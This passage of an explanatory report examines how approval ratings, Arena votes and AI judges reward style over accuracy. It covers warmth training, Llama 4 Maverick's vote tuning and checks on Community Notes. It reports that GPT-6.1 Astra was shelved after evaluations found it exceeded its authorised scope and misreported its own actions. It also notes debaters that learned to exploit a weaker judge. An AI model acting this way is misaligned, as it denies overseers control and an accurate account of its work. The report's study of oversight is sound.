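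Retraining alone does not seem to explain the rise in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points. Rewriting could still have removed some facts from the training replies, since the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. Telling two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

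The experiment suggests that training on user approval could indirectly cause errors. If users give higher ratings to friendly answers, a developer who rewards those ratings will make the model friendlier, and the model may become less accurate even if no user ever prefers a false answer to a true one. The experiment didn't measure the effect of training on approval, because nobody rated these models for helpfulness.

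Ordinary tests might not reveal the loss. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A company that relied on such tests would have seen good results, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a release that failed its tests

OpenAI made a different decision in September 2026 about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

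The reason was poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.

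Users' ratings would have been a poor way to detect either fault. A user who receives finished work may not know that the model exceeded its permissions to produce it. If the model also misreports what it did, the user is rating a false account of the work. A test that records the model's actions and compares them with its report doesn't depend on the user noticing.

The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used evaluations of deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Sixteen months later, such evaluations helped block one. But this decision was easier than the one in April 2025, because the worrying evidence came from formal tests rather than a few testers' impressions. We can't infer from it whether OpenAI would now hold back a model only because testers felt uneasy, if users liked the model and it passed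 every test.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, supports the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The GPT-4o update strengthens that argument, because in both cases OpenAI chose the tests and decided how much each result counted, although it had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

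## What votes between chatbot answers reward

OpenAI chose the tests for both of those releases. On Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, anyone can vote, and voters don't know which company made the answer they prefer. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. It has more than 5 million users a month.

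### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or click "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

To rank the models, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a single strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the formula. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

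P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*)))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Leaderboards usually show these strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search 1,150.6 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search 999.2. That lead of 151.4 points equals a strength gap of about 0.87, so the formula predicts that Gemini will win about 70.5% of their battles, leaving ties aside.

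Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every score would change none of the predictions. If every model on the site gave false answers, one would still come first. Arena also publishes a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank a model could hold within the margins of error. The spread accounts for chance in the votes, but not for a bias that most voters share.

Comparisons have the advantage that their results can stay stable even when people approve of fewer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The vote records contain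 no prompts or answers, so they can't show whether people had come to expect more or were noticing more mistakes. Either way, an answer that passed an approval threshold in 2023 might have failed it a year later.

### More citations, relevant or not

From 18 March to 8 May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues ran Search Arena, a section of the site for chatbots that search the web. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. The answers included links that voters could open.

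To find out whether the links supported the answers, the researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 documents. A Gemini model split each answer into claims, matched each claim with its citation, and judged whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Human experts checked some of these judgements. The researchers then added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley–Terry model to see which types were associated with winning.

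| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of beating an equally strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57.2% |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 56.7% |
| More citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

The last column shows the formula's result for an answer that leads by one unit on the study's normalised scale. The first two rows use all the votes, and the other three use the smaller sample.

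Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence voters. This is plausible, since voters who opened the links and cared whether they supported the answer should have favoured supporting citations more strongly. But the analysis is correlational. An answer with more claims has room for more citations of both types, and voters may have liked the extra detail. The result also concerns whether sources support the claims citing them, not whether those claims are true.

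Community Notes raters did better on this point, favouring faithful notes in Wu and colleagues' study of health notes. Workload may partly explain the difference, because a typical Search Arena answer had about six citations, several times as many as a note.

Voters' preferences also depended on what they had asked for. When they wanted a single fact, the coefficient for length fell to 0.156. The number of citations had its largest effect when they wanted analysis and no significant effect when they wanted practical guidance, perhaps because people can try the advice for themselves. Voters were slightly less likely to prefer an answer that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). That could be good judgement, since one rejected answer cited Wikipedia for sports news and the winner cited a more up-to-date news site.

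### Controlling for style

In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, called style control, which adds style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b* + *γz*)))

Here *z* is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and *γ* is the weight voters give it. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. It estimated *γ* together with the models' strengths, so the strengths show how well each model would do against rivals that wrote in the same style. LMSYS controlled for length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

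| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Leaving out a feature shifts its effect to whatever accompanies it, which may be another style feature or the model's own strength.

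Suppose two models are equally accurate and write equally long answers, but one always sounds confident, and voters prefer its answers 60% of the time. If nobody measures confidence, the confident model will still lead by about 70 points after style control, no matter how many people vote.

Arena's style controls had also counted the effect of a cheerful tone as part of a model's strength. Arena later added controls for emoji and sentiment, using an AI model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

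Arena continues to find new biases in its votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two corrections from May 2026, for votes collected by turning ordinary chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena could correct for both biases because it knew each answer's position and maker. It would be much harder to measure whether an answer flatters the user, as the withdrawn GPT-4o did, or contains a convincing but made-up claim.

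Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. It hoped to settle such cases with randomised trials. Style also affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and in August 2025 Arena went back to the plain formula as the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

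### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025 the site, then still called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's battles along with a complaint about Meta. The site wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the statement.

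Meta had announced Maverick as a model anyone could download, but the launch announcement, also on Willison's site, advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental model's answers in the published battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

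Meta did not deny the tuning. AI News quotes a spokesperson who called the model a "chat optimized version we experimented with" and said that it also performed well on the site. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta had not mentioned that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. That model ranked about 32nd when the site tested it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked higher.

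The gap between the two versions is good evidence that a developer can move a model up many places in the ranking by tuning it for votes. It doesn't show that the tuned version was less accurate, because the votes didn't measure accuracy. The model fell when the ranking controlled for sentiment, which suggests that tone accounted for part of its score.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a model on the leaderboard before its official release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These rules would have caught the Maverick substitution, but a company can still tune a model for votes as long as it releases that same model.

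Companies may also privately test several unreleased variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises this practice because a company can report only its best score, which is best-of-*n* selection applied to whole models. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena replied that the selection bias vanishes rapidly. It now marks such scores as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. These votes correct for luck, but any advantage from emoji remains because new voters like emoji too.

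### How well votes match expert judgement

In an early test, Chiang and colleagues gave Berkeley graduate students 160 battles, each between GPT-4 Turbo and another model. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked the facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| Opponent | Agreement between users and each expert | Agreement between the two experts |
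|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues consider this decent quality. They attribute the gap between users and experts mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. When experts disagreed with each other, it was usually because the prompt had no single correct answer.

Much of the agreement between users and experts could arise by chance. Against Llama 2, users preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert preferred it 89.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree in about 75% of battles if there were no ties. Users and the first expert actually agreed in 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between users and experts, agreement was about 5 to 12 points above chance.

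A single vote is therefore a poor guide to which answer an expert would choose. The ranking can still be right, because users and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of both opponents. Over thousands of votes, careless mistakes cancel out if they favour no model in particular, but a bias towards longer answers or more citations remains.

Agreement was lower in Search Arena, where the models were closer in quality. Excluding ties, three experts who reviewed 100 battles agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a sample that small, the margin of error is at least nine percentage points. Miroyan and colleagues note that only the user knows what a prompt was asking for, so the expert isn't always the better judge.

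The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers hid the citations. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat section twice, once with web search and once without. Over 544 battles between the two versions there was no clear winner, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without and 245 ties. But on requests for a fact, voters significantly preferred the version with search. They had no links to sway them, and web search greatly improves Gemini models' scores on factual questions with known answers, so they were probably choosing the more accurate version. They may also have been responding partly to exact dates and figures, which look convincing even when they are wrong.

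Miroyan and colleagues also compared the votes directly with accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with known answers. Across ten search models, accuracy correlated with win rate at 0.58, which could be chance with so few models. The test was also too easy to show much difference between the models, which all answered between 89% and 93% of a 500-question sample correctly.

Yet the same models' win rates ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o mini with search, the smallest OpenAI model, answered 91.2% of the questions correctly and won the fewest battles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly and won the most. Accuracy on simple facts can't explain that difference, but accuracy on harder questions might, since only about a fifth of Search Arena's prompts asked for a simple fact. Most of the other prompts have no answer key to test this against.

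Arena has tried to make its votes more informative by concentrating on difficult prompts. Its Expert leaderboard, introduced in November 2025, uses the 5.5% of prompts that need the deepest and most specific reasoning. People who write such prompts may be better at spotting errors in the answers, though the ranking still depends on what they prefer. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures by AI agents that voters could easily miss, such as false attribution and false claims to have finished a task.

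## Checking accuracy before helpfulness

Voters and raters both miss errors, so a platform may want to check for errors separately, before asking people what they find helpful. Wu and colleagues designed a system for health notes, CrowdNotes+, that works this way. It uses AI models to write and check notes, and a note must pass two checks on its sources before its helpfulness counts.

### Three checks in a fixed order

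The first two checks, relevance and faithfulness to sources, are the same ones GPT-4.1 applied in the audit of human notes. The third check, helpfulness, is whether the note gives readers useful context by the standards of Community Notes. HealthJudge, the small medical model trained to predict raters' verdicts, does this check.

A note that fails one check doesn't go on to the next. The chance of passing all three is therefore

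P(all three) = P(relevant) × P(faithful, if relevant) × P(helpful, if relevant and faithful)

On X, a note with a bad source can still satisfy the tag rule if raters praise its clarity. In CrowdNotes+, a note that fails the source check can't pass, whatever its other strengths.

Raters approved the false note about Taylor Swift's bodyguard, and a judge that considered only helpfulness would probably do the same. The note would also pass the relevance check, since the linked Daily Mail article was about the same man. But it contradicts the article's account of his job, so it should fail the faithfulness check before its calm tone could count in its favor.

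### How AI-written notes did

Wu and colleagues tested 15 models on the posts from their audit of 1,268 human notes. Each model wrote one set of notes from the contributors' links and another from its own web search. When searching, it could cite no more pages than the contributor had, and only pages that existed when the contributor wrote. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall results.

| Posts | o3's sources | Relevant | Faithful, if relevant | Helpful, if both | All three |
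|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human note rated Helpful | Contributor's links | 89.3% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Human note rated Helpful | Own search | 95.7% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 92.11% |
| Human note rated Not Helpful | Contributor's links | 71.5% | 95.6% | 59.6% | 40.7% |
| Human note rated Not Helpful | Own search | 92.0% | 97.8% | 78.1% | 70.19% |

In the first group, 73.2% of the human notes passed all three checks, compared with 5.5% in the second. The second figure was bound to be low, because HealthJudge learned to predict raters' verdicts and raters had rejected all of those notes.

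The comparison on faithfulness is more informative. On posts in the first group, contributors had distorted a relevant source in 89 notes, while o3, using the same links, did so in about 10. This suggests that many distortions come from careless summarising, which a model can fix without finding better sources. But o3 also had an advantage because it wrote from the same short passages that GPT-4.1 then used to check the note, whereas a contributor could have relied on any part of the page.

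Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, passed only 49% of the time in the first group when it used web search, well below the human notes, so the checks did not simply favour AI writing. Search quality also affected the results. When Wu and colleagues removed either the varied search queries or the step that picked the most useful pages, o3's pass rate in that group fell to about 79%.

These percentages measure how often notes passed, so they don't show that the checks improved any of them. Used as a filter, the checks would have stopped about 8% of o3's notes in the first group and 30% in the second. About two-thirds of the failures in the second group came at the helpfulness check.

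Wu and colleagues also had three people compare AI and human notes in 100 pairs without knowing which was which. The three preferred o3's note in 87% of pairs, GPT-4.1's in 77% and that of MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, in 62%. Accuracy was only one of five criteria, along with relevance, specificity, neutrality and helpfulness, and raters had already rejected half of the human notes. The result is better evidence that people like the AI notes than that the notes are accurate.

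### Reusing the checks in a system that learns

In June 2026, several of the same researchers applied the checks to a system that learns from its earlier notes. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, which searches for evidence, writes a note, and then has an AI judge review the whole process. Another model turns the review into short lessons for later posts. One lesson might be to look up the original source and the denominator whenever a post quotes a health statistic. The underlying model, MedGemma-27B, doesn't change, but EvoNote had built up 4,277 lessons by the end of the main test.

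Fu and colleagues kept the three checks unchanged and added a filter for X's 280-character limit. They used 1,200 posts, divided equally among text, images and video. EvoNote's notes passed all three checks and the filter 81.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a version without lessons and 38.3% for the human notes. On 300 later posts whose human notes had no verdict yet, EvoNote's notes passed 82.0% of the time and the human notes 45.3%.

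EvoNote took just under two minutes per note. Wu and colleagues found that the first human note on a misleading health post typically appeared after 10.4 hours, and that the first verdict took another 7.2 hours. Writing notes faster can remove most of the first delay once somebody has flagged the post, but not the time people spend rating them.

### An AI judge is another proxy

Writers can learn to write inaccurate notes that a model approves, just as they can with raters. In the earlier invented case, a writing tool helped only misleading notes, and the platform published 534 accurate notes and 134 misleading ones. If a source check passed 95% of the accurate notes and 30% of the misleading ones, 507 accurate notes and 40 misleading ones would remain, and the misleading share would fall from 20% to 7%.

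If writers then learn to satisfy the check and 90% of misleading notes pass it, 121 get through and their share returns to 19%. The check would still block 27 accurate notes. It would also help less from the start if it tended to miss the same errors the raters miss.

This happened in the experiments that trained models on mathematics with AI judges. Nobody has shown the same for notes, but some of the same conditions are present in EvoNote. It learns from the feedback of a judge that assesses whether a note is understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy. Fu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 compare EvoNote's notes with human ones on the same four qualities, and EvoNote won 89.6% of the time. That figure partly measures how well EvoNote learned the criteria. Its pass rate on the three checks is fairer evidence, because the feedback it learned from didn't come from those checks.

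Even a perfect faithfulness check would not guarantee that a note is true. Without the word "gas", the note about the collapsing building in Montargis could have described Le Monde's report correctly and still been wrong about the video. A model can also choose a weaker source than a person would, and a faithful summary of a poor source would pass the check. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a post misrepresented a study of deaths, and the contributor linked to the original article in the BMJ while the model linked to a press release.

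The objection about authority is harder to answer with better technology. Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. If a model could veto notes before people saw them, the company that chose the model and wrote its instructions would partly decide which corrections people could consider. X's source filter already rejects some drafts, but only those by X's own AI writer. If X applied the filter to everyone's notes, it would have a power it says it doesn't have.

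Wu and colleagues don't recommend full automation either. They want people to verify the evidence, and they warn that moderators may trust a model too readily because it sounds authoritative.

### Checking the judge

One reply to these objections is to test the AI judge against people, but it matters how the test is done. Fu and colleagues ran two such tests on the GPT-4.1 judge that compared notes. In the first, annotators saw the judge's decisions and reasons, and accepted 98 out of 100. In the second, annotators judged another 100 pairs without seeing its decisions, and agreed with it on 91.

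A judge that always chose EvoNote's note would have agreed with people in 95 of those pairs, more than the AI judge's 91. The AI judge preferred the human note in 14 pairs, and people agreed in only five of them. Its mistakes did not favour EvoNote, but the test provides little evidence that it can recognise a better human note.

The relevance and faithfulness checks have not had a blind test of this kind. Fu and colleagues relied on the earlier validation, in which annotators had seen GPT-4.1's reasoning. A stronger test would have doctors read the full sources and judge the notes before comparing their verdicts with the model's.

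Regular audits would help detect writers that learn to satisfy the judge. Fact-checkers would examine a random sample of notes, including some that the check had blocked, and keep the sample secret from the people training the writers. With 300 notes and a true error rate of 10%, their estimate would usually be within about 3.4 percentage points of the true rate. If the pass rate rose between audits while accuracy did not, the writers would probably have learned to exploit the check.

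### Showing raters evidence

A check can also advise raters and leave the decision to them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of advice works. Participants judged the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini and could research them online. Across all 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better than the AI.

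The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the AI's work on these uncertain sentences. Showing search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

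Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments had no clear effect, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

After the participants had gained more practice, the evidence no longer helped them. Their unaided accuracy on the full set was now 82.7%. The full version, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Many Community Notes contributors are also experienced, so a platform would need to keep testing whether its aids still work.

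Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They showed participants an AI model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but did not rise significantly where the model was wrong, so participants benefited mostly by adopting correct answers rather than catching errors. If the same model wrote a note and advised the note's raters, they could easily accept a mistake that appeared in both the note and the advice.

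### Debate and critique

The contest Li and colleagues proposed for raters, between two AI systems, is a form of debate. Researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested it on claims about COVID-19, a common subject of notes. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim before and after a discussion with GPT-4o. The discussion was either a debate, in which two copies of the model argued opposite sides over three rounds, or a session with a single adviser that argued for a side chosen at random.

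Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the 140 sessions where a person started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the person ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. One-sided persuasion is a fair model of a polished but misleading note, so these results are a good reason to show raters the opposing case.

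Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Each question had two possible answers, so the final figure is still only modestly better than chance. The starting figure was below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which implies a margin of error of about ten points. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting gave a higher accuracy of 65.3%.

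The comparison with a single adviser also favors debate, because the adviser in these experiments often had to defend a false answer, while a debate always included someone arguing for the true one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this problem by letting a model defend its own answer. A critic could then agree or disagree, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the answer was right.

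On programming and logic problems, adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

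That is encouraging for notes, because few contributors would read a long debate about a 280-character note. But the judges were AI models, and the problems had answers a computer could check. Carro and colleagues found that AI judges responded less consistently to debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. They also cite 2026 work in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it. None of these experiments had Community Notes contributors rate real notes with and without a critique, which is the test X would need.

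### Revising notes after feedback

Critiques can also go to the writer. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, studied AI feedback on notes that people had written, and found that counterarguments could be especially effective at raising the notes' helpfulness ratings. The 1,354 other participants who gave these ratings also scored whether the notes favoured Democrats or Republicans, but they did not score accuracy.

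X reversed these roles in February 2026 with Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes the notes and people give feedback. A contributor with a good record requests a note, and Grok drafts one. Automatic filters reject drafts that look like spam, have an unusual style or score low on an AI estimate of accuracy. Contributors then rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the system decides whether to write a new version.

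*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 note versions written on 10,600 posts up to 5 May 2026. About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, 21% concerned X's rules or whether a note was needed, and 16% asked for or supplied context. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable. The system used 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised sources and 31.3% of those about wording or format, but only 1.2% of those expressing moral or political opinions.

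The feedback made notes more popular, with the final version scoring significantly higher on average than the first, although scores often fell along the way. Revisions that used a challenge to a claim were associated with a gain of 0.085, which is substantial when the threshold is 0.40. But those that used a formatting suggestion gained almost as much (0.081), and those that used a comment on X's rules gained 0.086. Criticism of sources and the inclusion of a link or other checkable details had no clear effect. These estimates come from only 285 revisions, so the differences between them are uncertain.

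The researchers measured note scores and the time to a verdict, but not accuracy. A successful challenge might have led Grok to remove a false claim, or a true one that raters disliked. The researchers also did not test the AI accuracy filter. Fact-checking the first and last versions of a random sample of notes would show whether they had become more accurate as well as more popular.

Only 1.8% of these notes gained Helpful status and reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. The typical collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for the typical human note, and most people who rated a first version never rated the second. But 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note, so the format did produce notes on posts that other writers had missed.

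### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost | Delay | Accurate notes lost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI source checks with a veto | A few model calls per note | Short | Possibly many | The model and the company that sets it up |
| Evidence shown to raters | About 4 minutes per sentence in Jain and colleagues' tests | Slower ratings | None directly | Raters |
| Debate shown to raters | About 11 minutes per claim in Rahman and colleagues' tests | Much slower ratings | Some, if notes get fewer ratings | Raters |
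| Revision after feedback | Several rounds of rating | Longer than for other notes | Many may never reach a verdict | Raters, though a model picks the suggestions |
| Hidden audits | Experts' time on a few hundred notes | None | None directly | Raters, with auditors reporting errors |

A veto takes little work to run but could remove many notes that are true but badly sourced. Sending them back with the faulty passage marked would save some, since o3 wrote faithful notes from the same links.

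Aids for raters don't block notes, but they take time. If contributors spent 11 minutes on each note, many accurate notes would get too few ratings to reach the threshold. A platform could reserve debates for disputed notes on widely seen posts and give raters a shorter aid for other notes, such as the source passage most relevant to the note's main claim. X could test that aid by showing the passage to a random half of raters and having fact-checkers compare the notes each half approved.
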